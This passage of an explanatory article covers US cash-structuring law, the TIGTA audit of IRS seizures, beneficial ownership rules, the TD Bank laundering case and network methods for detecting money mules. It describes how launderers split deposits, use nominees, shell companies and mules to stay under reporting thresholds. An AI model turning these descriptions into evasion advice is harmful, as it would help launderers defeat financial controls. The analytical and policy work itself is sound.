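TIGTA's auditors randomly sampled closed investigations in which the IRS had made civil seizures mainly for structuring. They read the warrant affidavits, interview records, court papers and settlements to see whether the money had an illegal source or the owner had committed another offence.

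| Investigations, fiscal years 2012 to 2014 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Closed investigations available for sampling | 431 |
| In the random sample | 306 |
| Left after the auditors dropped five that did not fit | 301 |
| Documents sufficient to judge the source of the money | 278 |
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
| No evidence of an illegal source or activity | 252 |
| Of those 252, tax violations identified | 21 |
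| Of those 252, no tax violations identified | 231 |

In the last group of 231 investigations, the owners forfeited $17.1 million. Most of the 252 owners whose money had no illegal source were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. In 41 of those cases, the suspicious transactions were withdrawals. Owners such as jewellers and scrap dealers said they had used the withdrawn cash to buy stock.

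The figure of 252 out of 278, or 91%, covers only the cases that the IRS chose to pursue, so it doesn't show how many people who split cash have clean money. Agents seeking "quick hits" also had little reason to look for another crime. The auditors found no evidence that the IRS had investigated a possible tax crime in most of the 231 cases, even though the pattern of transactions in many of them suggested tax avoidance. Some of those owners may have had something to hide that nobody looked for, but the IRS took their money without showing that they did.

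The auditors had warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 203 listed transactions on consecutive days. However, in 68 of them the owner had also made some transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 87, the bank had filed CTRs because the owner had made several smaller transactions on the same day that together exceeded $10,000. Only six of the 235 contained evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure.

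The IRS usually relied on later interviews to establish what the owner knew and intended. The auditors obtained records of 229 interviews, at least 210 of which took place after the seizure, including 128 on the same day. In 110 cases the agents told the owner about the seizure only at the end of the interview, and in 60 they did not mention it at all. They advised only five of the 229 owners of their rights, such as the right to remain silent. The IRS's procedures required this in tax investigations but not in structuring cases.

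In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping transactions below $10,000. These answers don't prove that every one of these owners meant to evade the reporting requirement, since someone may know about the form and keep deposits small for another reason. But they make the audit poor evidence that most of the owners were innocent of structuring, and it is much better evidence that the IRS didn't do enough to separate the guilty from the innocent.

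In 54 interviews, the owner gave an explanation the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash the business could handle. The auditors could confirm that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those cases. Another 30 owners gave explanations such as advice from a friend or bank employee, or the "hassle" of filling out forms. In 39 cases, the owner admitted wanting to keep the transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar".

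### Settlements under threat of prosecution

A judge decides what the owner intended only if the case reaches court. Among the 301 investigations, one owner pursued her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed the 90-day deadline, so the court did not rule on whether she had structured the money.

The others had reasons to settle, since litigation is expensive and they knew the government could also bring criminal charges. TIGTA found written evidence in at least 37 cases that the government had agreed not to prosecute as part of a settlement over the money. The auditors could not tell whether officials had raised the threat of prosecution solely to get the money, which would have been improper. They thought 37 was probably an undercount, because witnesses had told Congress that officials often bargained orally.

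In one case, a convenience store owner who spoke limited English alleged that agents and local police had blocked the exits, searched the shop with dogs and loudly told him to sign a form consenting to the forfeiture. The IRS denied that he had been in custody. He got all his money back after the Institute for Justice took his case.

Settlements also bore little relation to what the owners had done. A car dealer who said that he routinely deposited less than $10,000 as a business practice lost all $262,000 that agents had seized. In another case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. Agents seized $500,000 from him but returned $450,000. If splitting is wrong because it is meant to evade a report, the gun dealer should have lost more than the car dealer.

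### Refunds and limits on seizure

The IRS agreed with five of TIGTA's nine recommendations and partly agreed with one. It accepted that its agents should investigate reasonable explanations, and it stopped them from asking owners to sign consents to forfeiture. It rejected recommendations for guidance on bargaining over prosecution and for procedures to make outcomes more consistent, saying that federal prosecutors control most settlements. It also objected to TIGTA's $17.1 million figure because the law does not require structured money to have an illegal source. TIGTA did not dispute the law, but replied that the IRS's own procedures gave the purpose of its forfeiture programme as disrupting criminal enterprises.

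TIGTA wanted the IRS to return the money in the 231 cases without waiting for the owners to ask. The IRS instead invited petitions from people whose money it had taken since October 2009. Fort (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service* that the IRS had sent more than 1,800 letters about 691 cases and received 464 petitions. It had the power to decide 208 of them itself. It granted 174 and returned all the money at stake in them, about $9.9 million.

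The other 256 petitions concerned forfeitures that had gone through the courts, so the Department of Justice had to decide them. The IRS recommended relief in 194. *Update on the Joint IRS and DOJ Efforts to Return Seized Funds* (Cronan, 2018) describes the department's 18-month review of the petitions. If each petition concerned a different case, at least 227 of the 691 cases produced no petition. TIGTA had warned that owners might be reluctant to deal with the government again after it had told them they had committed a felony.

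The IRS could reverse its 2014 policy, which also left "exceptional circumstances" undefined. In 2019 Congress put a limit into the forfeiture statute. Under section 5317 of the U.S. Code, the IRS may seize property for a claimed structuring violation only if the property came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal a violation of another criminal law or regulation. An edition of the U.S. Code checked in April 2026 still contains this limit. The limit applies to civil seizures by the IRS and does not change section 5324, so structuring lawful money is still a crime.

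### Does splitting need its own offence?

If structuring were not a crime, a customer could deposit $9,900 on each of 20 business days, $198,000 in all, without triggering a CTR or breaking the law. If the reporting rule added up deposits over a longer window, he could make smaller deposits over a longer period. The offence depends on his purpose, so he cannot avoid it by spreading out the deposits.

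If structuring were not a crime, a bank that suspected him of evading the reporting rules would still have to file a SAR, so investigators could learn of the $198,000. Making it a crime adds a penalty that may discourage him from trying, and it lets prosecutors punish him when they cannot link the money to a more serious crime. But the penalty deters only people who know about it, and since 1994 prosecutors have not had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

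The main objection is that lawful businesses produce the same pattern. A shop whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash will naturally make deposits just below that amount. The shopkeeper commits no crime, because she isn't trying to evade a report, but this is of little help if investigators seize the money in her account before asking about the insurance. Under the October 2025 guidance, such deposits do not by themselves require even a SAR, and a seizure calls for much more evidence than a confidential report does.

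The IRS defended seizing money first by arguing that owners might otherwise move it. That concern is serious for a drug trafficker's account but much weaker for a restaurant with a fixed address, regular takings and tax returns that agents can check.

Some owners did split deposits to avoid a report but had nothing else to hide. Blackmun's argument applies to them, since without the report the government cannot easily tell them from launderers. This justifies some penalty for withholding the information, but not taking all the money, because if these owners had deposited it all at once, the bank would have filed the report and they would have kept the money.

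The 2019 limit largely follows this distinction, but only for civil seizures. TIGTA's sample included nine cases in which prosecutors charged lawful businesses and their owners with structuring without evidence of any other crime. Congress could protect people like them by restoring the requirement that a defendant know structuring is illegal. This would make some prosecutions harder, but a bank could remove much of that difficulty by giving the customer a written warning when it first suspects splitting.

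## Identifying the person behind several accounts and companies

Suppose Irene owns a café, a car wash and a laundrette in the United States. Each is a separate company with its own account at the same bank, and each deposits $4,000 in cash on the same day. The bank must file a CTR if it treats the companies as one person, whose deposits total $12,000, but not if it treats them as three persons who deposited $4,000 each.

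A bank must decide whose cash to count together before it can calculate a total. A spending limit on AI agents requires the same decision when one principal runs several copies of an agent.

### When several companies count as one person

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (FIN-2012-G001, 2012) sets out how banks should decide, starting with who made the deposits. If Irene carries all three bags to the counter herself and the bank knows it, the bank must report $12,000, even if the companies are entirely separate.

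If three employees bring in cash, the bank must work out whom they are acting for. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent persons, even if they have the same owner. This follows company law, which gives a corporation a legal identity apart from its owners. Unless the bank has evidence that the companies are not independent, it keeps their totals separate.

Such facts concern how the companies operate, including whether they share employees and an address, whether one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses, and whether the business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal bills. In FinCEN's example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their money. When an employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should file one CTR for $11,000 that lists both companies.

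The same three deposits of $4,000 can therefore produce different totals:

| What the bank knows about Irene's companies | Who brings the cash | Totals | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff, premises and money | Three employees | $4,000, $4,000 and $4,000 | No |
| Separate staff, premises and money | Irene | $12,000 | Yes |
| The café and car wash share staff and money, but the laundrette is separate | Three employees | $8,000 and $4,000 | No |
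| All three share staff and pay each other's expenses | Three employees | $12,000 | Yes |

A bank's own records can reveal that separate businesses are run together, as an earlier ruling from August 2001 shows. It concerned a "Mr. Smith", the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and account. But when one account held too little for a withdrawal, the money came from any of the three accounts, regardless of which business would receive it. One account also paid the wages of all the employees. FinCEN concluded that the businesses did not operate separately and that the bank had to add their cash transactions together.

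A bank makes this judgement from information it obtains in the ordinary course of business, so it does not have to visit the laundrette to see who works there. Once it has decided, it has no further discretion. If it concludes that the companies are not independent, it should combine their cash from then on, and otherwise it should keep the cash separate. FinCEN offers no universal rule for weighing the facts, so two careful banks could reach different conclusions about Irene.

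Adding companies together whenever they share an owner would be simpler, but it would count some cash towards more than one person's total. If Irene owned the café with her brother, he owned a garage with a friend, and the friend owned a shop with Irene, each company's cash would count towards two people's totals. Banks would also have to report the ordinary takings of many families with several shops. Checking whether companies pool their money avoids most of these problems, but it favours good bookkeeping. An owner who pays the car wash's rent from the café's account for convenience will have her cash added together, while one with a careful accountant and separate staff will not, even if far more cash passes through her companies.

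### The ownership test and the control test

Before a bank can consider whether the companies are independent, it has to know that Irene is behind all three. Banks get this information mainly through FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule, which dates from 2016 and took effect in 2018. The rule requires banks, securities brokers and dealers, mutual funds and certain futures and commodities brokers to identify the beneficial owners of most companies and other legal entities that open accounts with them. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or account.

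Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the rule's two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing the company. If Irene owns 60% of the café, her brother 30% and a cousin 10%, and a hired manager runs it, the bank could record Irene, her brother and the manager. No more than four people can each own 25%, so the two tests require at most five names.

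For each of them, the bank obtains a name, date of birth, address and identifying number, and the person opening the account certifies that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank then has to verify each beneficial owner's identity, for instance by checking a passport. As National Law Review explains, this is different from establishing that the person owns or controls the company. Irene's passport shows who she is, but not whether she owns shares in the café.

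A bank may rely on what the customer tells it about ownership unless it knows facts that reasonably cast doubt on it. A company could therefore name a real person with a genuine passport who owns none of it, and the bank could carry out every required identity check without discovering this. Requiring proof of ownership would make such a lie harder, but banks would have to examine share records, partnership agreements or trust deeds for each account, and FinCEN originally estimated that the rule applied to about 8 million new accounts a year. The customer would often have to supply those documents as well.

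Accurate ownership records alone do not change the cash total a bank counts toward a currency transaction report (CTR). Bankers Compliance's *CTRs* quotes a 2018 FinCEN FAQ answer that told banks to keep presuming that businesses with a common owner operate independently unless they have an affirmative reason to believe otherwise. A bank can use the records to identify which companies to compare, but it still needs evidence of how they operate.

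### Dividing a percentage

The 25% test is a threshold, and people can divide ownership to stay below it much as they divide cash. If five people each hold 20% of a company, the ownership test identifies none of them. More generally, a rule that covers anyone holding at least a fraction p of a company covers nobody when ownership is split equally among more than 1/p people. That takes at least five people when the threshold is 25%, and at least eleven when it is 10%.

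Splitting shares is harder than splitting a deposit, however, because one man can make five deposits by himself but cannot be five shareholders. He also cannot avoid the test by holding shares through companies, because the rule counts indirect ownership. If he holds 15% in his own name and another 15% through a company he wholly owns, he owns 30%. The list of shareholders would show one person and one company, both below the threshold, so the bank has to know who owns the company before it can add the percentages. This is the same difficulty that the ownership test is meant to help with under the cash rule.

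He could also ask friends to hold shares for him. If the friends really own their shares, nobody has a large stake and the ownership test gives the right answer, although it does not reveal that they might act together. If they only lend their names, he is still the owner and the company's certification is false. The two arrangements can look identical on paper, so a bank that checks only identities usually cannot tell them apart.

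The control test provides some protection because the bank needs one name even if no shareholder reaches 25%. But a hired manager can satisfy the test, so the bank may learn who runs the café each day without learning who receives its profits.

### Fewer repeat checks

Under the original rule, banks had to identify and verify a company's owners again each time it opened another account, even if the owners had not changed. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of 13 February, relieved banks of this duty. They must still do these checks when a company opens its first account, and afterwards only if they learn facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question or if their own risk-based procedures require it.

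WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change because collecting the same information again has little value and greatly inconveniences customers. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, FinCEN thought the change was unlikely to undermine its risk-based framework. A bank that keeps one ownership record per customer and links every account to it may even find it easier to add up transactions across accounts than a bank that keeps a separate form for each account.

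The bank does lose a routine chance to notice a change of owner. Suppose Irene sells the car wash to a stranger and the company later opens a savings account. The original rule would have required the bank to ask for the owners' names again. Under the relief, it might keep listing Irene until its next review of the customer, and so look for links between the car wash and the wrong companies.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make the relief a permanent part of the rule. It has asked for comments on whether a bank should have to check again when it doubts the "reliability" of the old information, or whether to add a measure such as "continuing accuracy". Holland & Knight notes that a suspected change of owner may raise doubts about accuracy rather than reliability. Irene's certification was reliable when she signed it and became wrong on the day of the sale, so "continuing accuracy"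 would make the bank's duty clearer.

The proposal would also let banks obtain ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it. When a later review calls for an update, the bank could rely on the old certification if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is still correct and the bank knows of nothing that suggests otherwise. This would reduce paperwork, but a second source that only repeats what the company says about its shareholders would add no evidence of who owns it.

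The more disputed changes concern immigration. Banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number as a beneficial owner's identifying number. The IRS issues these numbers to people who need a taxpayer number but do not qualify for a Social Security number. Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification* points out that having one does not establish the holder's immigration status. Owners who are not US persons could use a passport or certain other official documents instead. This may make accounts harder to link, since many countries issue a new number with each new passport, while a taxpayer number normally stays the same.

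The proposed text would also expressly permit banks to ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and right to work where other risk indicators or supervisory concerns warrant it. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) warns that the proposal does not define these indicators or concerns or address anti-discrimination law, so banks that ask could face discrimination claims. The questions would be optional, though, and banks would not have to screen every customer. This protects banks that prefer not to ask, but does less for an owner who is asked and has no way of knowing which indicator prompted the question.

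Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and FinCEN proposes that a final rule take effect 90 days after publication. Until then the 2016 rule still applies, with the February relief.

### What remains of company reporting in the United States

A bank's records cover only its own customers. If Irene's three companies each use a different bank, each bank may know that she owns one company but not the others. An investigator has to find all three banks before connecting the companies.

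The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, was meant to help investigators identify company owners more quickly by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that the requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, which had filed about 15 million reports by the time the government narrowed it. Fewer than half of the covered companies had therefore filed. Conflicting court orders had repeatedly suspended and revived the requirement around the deadline of 1 January 2025.

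In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the beneficial ownership reporting law against US companies and then exempted them through an interim rule. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the rule took effect three days later, and the reporting duty now applies only to certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction. Those companies report only owners who are not US persons.

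Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argue that Congress never authorised FinCEN to exempt every domestic company, and they say the exemption removed more than 99.9% of the companies covered. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, the number fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. The states also say that a foreign company can avoid the remaining duty by setting up an American subsidiary for its US business. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the lawsuit does not change anyone's obligations for now, but domestic companies might have to report again if the states win.

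The Treasury's case for the exemption is mainly about cost. It told small businesses that the change would save them billions of dollars a year, and argued that "indiscriminate collection" would not give law enforcement highly valuable information. Each billion dollars is about $30 per company across 33 million companies, a small amount for a firm with an accountant. But nearly all the companies that pay it are honest, and critics also objected to the steep penalties for owners who got the paperwork wrong.

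Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, who have filed a separate suit, reply that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter, so the information is useful only if the government has already collected it. Without it, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another and often get incomplete or inaccurate answers. This is a good argument for a register in principle, but the American one operated too briefly, and with too many companies missing, to show how often it would have helped.

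FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about US companies and US persons. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) gives February 2027 as the deadline. Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues add in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* that FinCEN intends to carry out the deletion only once and will not confirm it to individual companies. The owners have a fair privacy claim, since they gave their details under a duty that no longer exists. But if a court restored the duty after the deletion, millions of them would have to file the same details again. Waiting for the courts would avoid that, though FinCEN would hold the data somewhat longer.

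### Who may look in a European register

The European Union has kept its registers, and its main dispute has been over who may read them. A 2018 directive required each member state to let anyone see who owned the companies registered there. Banks also had to report differences between the register and what they knew about a customer, which gave them a record to check the customer's statements against.

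In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to data on companies' beneficial owners in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. One claimant said his work took him to dangerous countries and that publication would put him at risk of kidnapping. The court held that opening the data to everyone seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and that the EU had not shown such broad access to be strictly necessary. It accepted that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering had a legitimate interest in the data.

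Directive (EU) 2024/1640 follows that distinction. Public authorities that investigate money laundering have direct access to the registers, and banks may consult them when they check customers. Other people must show a legitimate interest, which the directive presumes for journalists, academics and civil society organisations whose work concerns money laundering or related crimes. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

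Supporters of public registers object that a reporter may not know which company matters until she has searched many of them, and that having to apply for access slows her down. This loss is small for adding up transactions, because the bank can do that if it knows that Irene owns both the café and the car wash, even if her neighbours can't look it up.

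## Splitting across many people and banks

Irene's bank can add up her companies' cash because ownership records link the companies to her. A criminal can avoid this by using accounts that belong to other people, because even accurate ownership records won't link those accounts to him. Structuring through several people or accounts is called smurfing. If those people use different banks, no single bank can add up all the payments.

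### Money mules and the sum nobody sees

The organiser of a smurfing scheme moves illicit money through the accounts of other people, called money mules, and regains control of it in collecting accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals recruit mules from outside their organisation for a short time, often young people or people short of money who hope for quick cash. Other mules are unaware of the scheme because criminals have hacked their accounts.

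Suppose every bank reviews any account that receives more than $10,000 within seven days. An organiser gives $32,000 in cash to four mules. Each mule pays $8,000 into her own account over the week, keeps $400 and sends $1,900 to each of four collecting accounts. Each of the eight accounts is at a different bank.

| Accounts | Received by each account | Received by the group | Review |
|---|---:|---:|---|
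| Four mule accounts | $8,000 | $32,000 | None |
| Four collecting accounts | $7,600 | $30,400 | None |

Maya is one of the mules. Her bank sees a customer who deposited some cash and made four modest transfers, which she might have done after selling a used car to repay friends. A rule that checks the total between each pair of accounts would find even less, since no pair exchanged more than $1,900.

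A limit on each account has the same weakness as a threshold for each deposit, because the organiser can always add another account. However, each new mule costs him a fee and might keep the money or talk to the police, so the limit still makes a large total riskier and more expensive to move. The limit would restrain a principal less if he could start another copy of an AI agent, with its own limit, at almost no cost.

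### What TD Bank had in its own records

Splitting can also succeed when most of the transactions go through one bank. On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate CTRs and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted, describes three networks that moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

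Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, ran the largest network, which moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He split ownership of the accounts among nominees, who lent him their names, and shell companies, which do no real business. He made no effort to keep deposits below $10,000 and sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day.

The bank filed CTRs on David's deposits, so the government learned the amounts. But a CTR must also name the person who conducts the transaction, and the bank's software filled in the account holder's details in advance. On 21 July 2020, a camera in a Manhattan branch recorded David handling a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background. The CTR named the account holder and the shell company, but not David. The bank filed 564 such reports, covering about $413 million, and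 an investigator searching them for one man with hundreds of millions in cash would have found many customers with smaller amounts.

Branch staff understood what was happening. One manager wrote to another in August 2020, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." When an employee asked how David's purchase of more than $1 million in bank cheques in one day was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some employees sent internal warnings to the compliance department, but the team that handled them was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020, a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop sending warnings about particular customers unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank accepted the risk.

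Head office also had the totals. Throughout 2020, the officer responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act received reports that singled out accounts linked to David. She said she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that one of the bank's top cash customers was a supposed clothing company linked to David, which handled $8 million to $20 million in cash a quarter, even during the pandemic. The officer's only comment was to ask for the report every quarter instead of every month. TD Bank neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond its guilty pleas.

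A second network, which claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery, used at least five shell companies. TD Bank knew the companies were connected because the same people could sign for their accounts. The network paid over $122 million in cash into one account and quickly transferred about $120 million of it to its other accounts at the bank. The bank filed no SAR until law enforcement contacted it, 13 months after the accounts opened.

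A single monitoring rule for large cash activity by businesses would have flagged both networks, without any analysis of who was connected to whom. The bank switched off these alerts in about 2011, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. The Department of Justice calculated that the rule would have produced about 161 alerts on the jewellery network's main account and 271 on David's business accounts.

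The third scheme split withdrawals instead of deposits. Launderers collected money at various banks, wired it to TD Bank accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five employees took bribes to open accounts for such schemes, and those accounts sent more than $39 million to Colombia in 194,940 withdrawals averaging about $200. The bank's policy allowed 15 cards per business account, but one network obtained up to 46, which let it withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account.

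An internal team had described this pattern in April 2019, after finding that some of the 74 accounts it studied had been opened on the same day with the same address. It recommended training, a search for similar accounts and an investigation into possible insiders. The bank did none of this over the next 18 months, partly because it worried about the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from the bank's accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

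Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank's automated system did not check 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value, or $18.3 trillion. It left out domestic automated clearing house payments, transfers between TD Bank accounts, and most cheques. Most of the unchecked money was presumably legitimate, but the system could not follow funds that a launderer moved from one TD Bank account to another.

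When the bank did add a payment type, it did not always adjust the thresholds. In 2020 it applied two existing rules to Zelle, a service for payments between individuals. The rules raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle payments were capped at $10,000 over 30 days, so they could hardly ever trigger an alert.

TD Bank agreed to a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452.4 million. FinCEN imposed a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, and two other regulators added smaller ones. The agencies credited some of these amounts against each other (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), and Fortune (2024) puts the combined total at $3.1 billion. According to FinCEN, the bank must also review its old transactions and file the SARs it missed.

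Prosecutions of individuals have continued. Morristown Minute reported that Wilfredo Aquino, a former assistant branch manager, pleaded guilty on 6 January 2026. According to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering*, he had taken more than $11,000 in gift cards from David and never named him in a CTR.

TD Bank held its compliance budget flat and told branches to stop reporting, so better detection software would not have solved its problems. But the Colombian scheme also had a cause outside the bank. In 2019, TD managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their policies and that the launderers those banks shut out were coming to TD. A bank that closes a mule's account protects itself, but unless it can warn other banks, the mule opens an account at one of them.

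### Looking for the shape of a network

To find a group of accounts, an analyst can draw each account as a point (a node) and each transfer as a line between two points (an edge). A fan-in is many accounts paying into one account, and a fan-out is one account paying many. In a scatter-gather pattern, money leaves one account, passes through several mules and comes together again. In a gather-scatter pattern, which is common in cryptocurrency laundering, one account collects money from many accounts and then sends it to many others.

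None of these shapes proves a crime. A landlord collecting rent creates a fan-in, and an employer paying wages creates a fan-out. Combinations of them are stronger evidence, because ordinary people rarely send money to the same destination through several strangers.

Deprez and colleagues turn this idea into a score for each account. Starting from Maya's account, their method takes everyone she deals with directly and everyone they deal with in turn. In its simplest form the score is

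score = b − w

where b is the share of possible links between those two groups that actually exist, and w is the share of possible links within the groups that exist. Mules tend to deal with the same collecting accounts but not with each other, so b is high and w is low.

Maya deals directly with the four collecting accounts, which also deal with the three other mules. All 3 × 4 = 12 possible links between these two groups exist, so b is 1. No payments pass between mules or between collecting accounts, so w is 0. Maya's score is 1, the highest possible. Another customer might have four contacts who each deal with three further people whom the other contacts do not know. Only 12 of the 48 possible links would then exist, and the customer's score would be 0.25 if there were no dealings within either group.

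The simple score doesn't use amounts or dates, so Maya's group would get the same score as four families who pay the same four tutors. An investigator still has to find out what the payments were for, but she can see why the score is high and explain it in a SAR. This is harder with graph neural networks, machine-learning models that learn patterns from the whole network but don't give a simple reason for each result.

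If Maya is the only mule at her bank, the bank cannot calculate the score because it does not know who else pays the four collecting accounts. If two of the mules had used the same bank, it could have noticed that both paid the same four outside accounts. This gives large banks an advantage, but a bank with two of the mules would still see only half the cash.

### How much the wider view finds

Real data for testing these methods is scarce, because banks cannot publish customers' payments and nobody knows about the laundering that investigators missed. Researchers often use synthetic data instead, such as a set that IBM released in 2023. In 2025, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, ran a larger experiment with the Bank of England, called *Project Hertha*. They simulated 1.8 million personal accounts at eight banks and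 308 million transactions over a year. The simulation included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved 1% of the accounts.

The experiment compared what banks found alone with what they found with help from the payment system's operator. A bank knows a lot about its own customers but sees only its own part of a network. The operator sees transfers between all the banks, but in this test it had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the accounts. It gave each account a risk score, which the banks fed into their own models.

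| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the system's scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Types of scheme used in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The five extra percentage points are a modest gain. Help from the payment system mattered most for schemes with many accounts at several banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of them. It added little for schemes that involved few accounts or relied partly on cash.

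A model's recall is the share of illicit accounts it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged accounts that are illicit. Raising one usually lowers the other. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of them were illicit. To find 51% of all illicit accounts, it had to flag many more, and precision fell to 27%, meaning almost three in four flagged accounts were not illicit.

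These results came from models trained on labelled examples of laundering. Models that looked for unusual behaviour found 6% of illicit accounts, while the payment system's trained model found 39%. Real banks have labels only for cases that somebody has caught, and those may differ from the cases nobody caught. The planted schemes also reflect what experts think laundering looks like. The BIS Innovation Hub expects its findings to apply to real retail payments, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

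### When banks may compare notes

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. They must first register with FinCEN, and the law then protects them from liability for sharing. Taking part is voluntary, and SARs remain secret. Maya's bank could use section 314(b) to ask about the collecting accounts, but it would first need a reason to suspect her.

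In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, opened COSMIC, a shared platform for such exchanges, with six large banks. A bank can use it to share details of a customer who shows certain warning signs. The platform first focused on the misuse of companies and trade finance and on the financing of weapons proliferation, so a student who lends out her account is not its main target.

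In 2020, five Dutch banks set up a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. It combined payments by their business customers, with codes in place of names, and searched them for patterns that no single bank could see. It could do this before any of the banks became suspicious. The banks began to wind down this joint monitoring in 2024, after the EU agreed new rules.

Those rules, in Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, allow banks to form partnerships to share information, but mainly about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk they need to clarify. This keeps most people's payments private from banks they have never used. It also excludes much of the data needed for a network search, because Maya looks like a low-risk customer until someone compares her payments with those of the other mules.

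### Pooling payments without exposing them

The objection to pooling all payment data is that nearly all of it concerns people nobody suspects. Bank transfers can reveal a person's illness, religion, politics or debts. The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that a bill to let banks jointly monitor customers' payments would lead to mass surveillance.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, completed in 2023, tested whether technology could answer this objection. It used synthetic data on more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The team tried three methods of protecting the data:

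- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Encrypting everything proved impractical because the files became too large, so the team used it only for personal details such as account identifiers.
- Local differential privacy adds random noise to the data before a bank shares it. The team applied this to the payments themselves. Too much noise can hide the patterns along with the people.
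- Federated learning leaves the data at each bank. The banks train a common model and exchange only the changes to it, so the model improves but no one sees a chain of payments from one bank to the next.

Conventional rules at separate banks found at most 25% of the launderers. With protected data pooled across borders, the best model found about 75%, with 80% fewer false alarms than the rules. Pooling within each country found about 60%. When the banks kept their data and used only federated learning, they found slightly under 70%, but false alarms fell by only 40% and the model could miss links between launderers.

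The threefold gain in detection overstates the effect of pooling, because the comparison also replaces simple rules with machine learning. Machine learning cut false alarms by about 40% even when each bank used it separately. In Project Hertha, where the banks had machine learning from the start, the view across banks added much less. Aurora's data was also unusually easy to work with, with the same format everywhere, no missing fields and no scheme longer than 14 days. The BIS Innovation Hub began a second phase in July 2025 to try the methods in real conditions.

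This protection also has limits. Encrypted personal details are still personal data if someone holds the key, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of a bank's data from the updates the bank sends to a shared model. Hertha's design avoids part of the problem because the payment system analyses transfers it already handles and sends the banks only risk scores. This design seems a better starting point than a new database of everyone's payments, even if it finds fewer launderers.

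Encryption does not protect a customer whom the model flags by mistake. If several banks receive the same warning and each closes his account, he may be unable to receive his wages. To address this, the EU regulation requires each bank to assess shared information itself before acting against a customer. These assessments require trained staff, and at TD Bank a single employee handled thousands of account-closure requests a year for a long period.

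## Lower thresholds and zero thresholds

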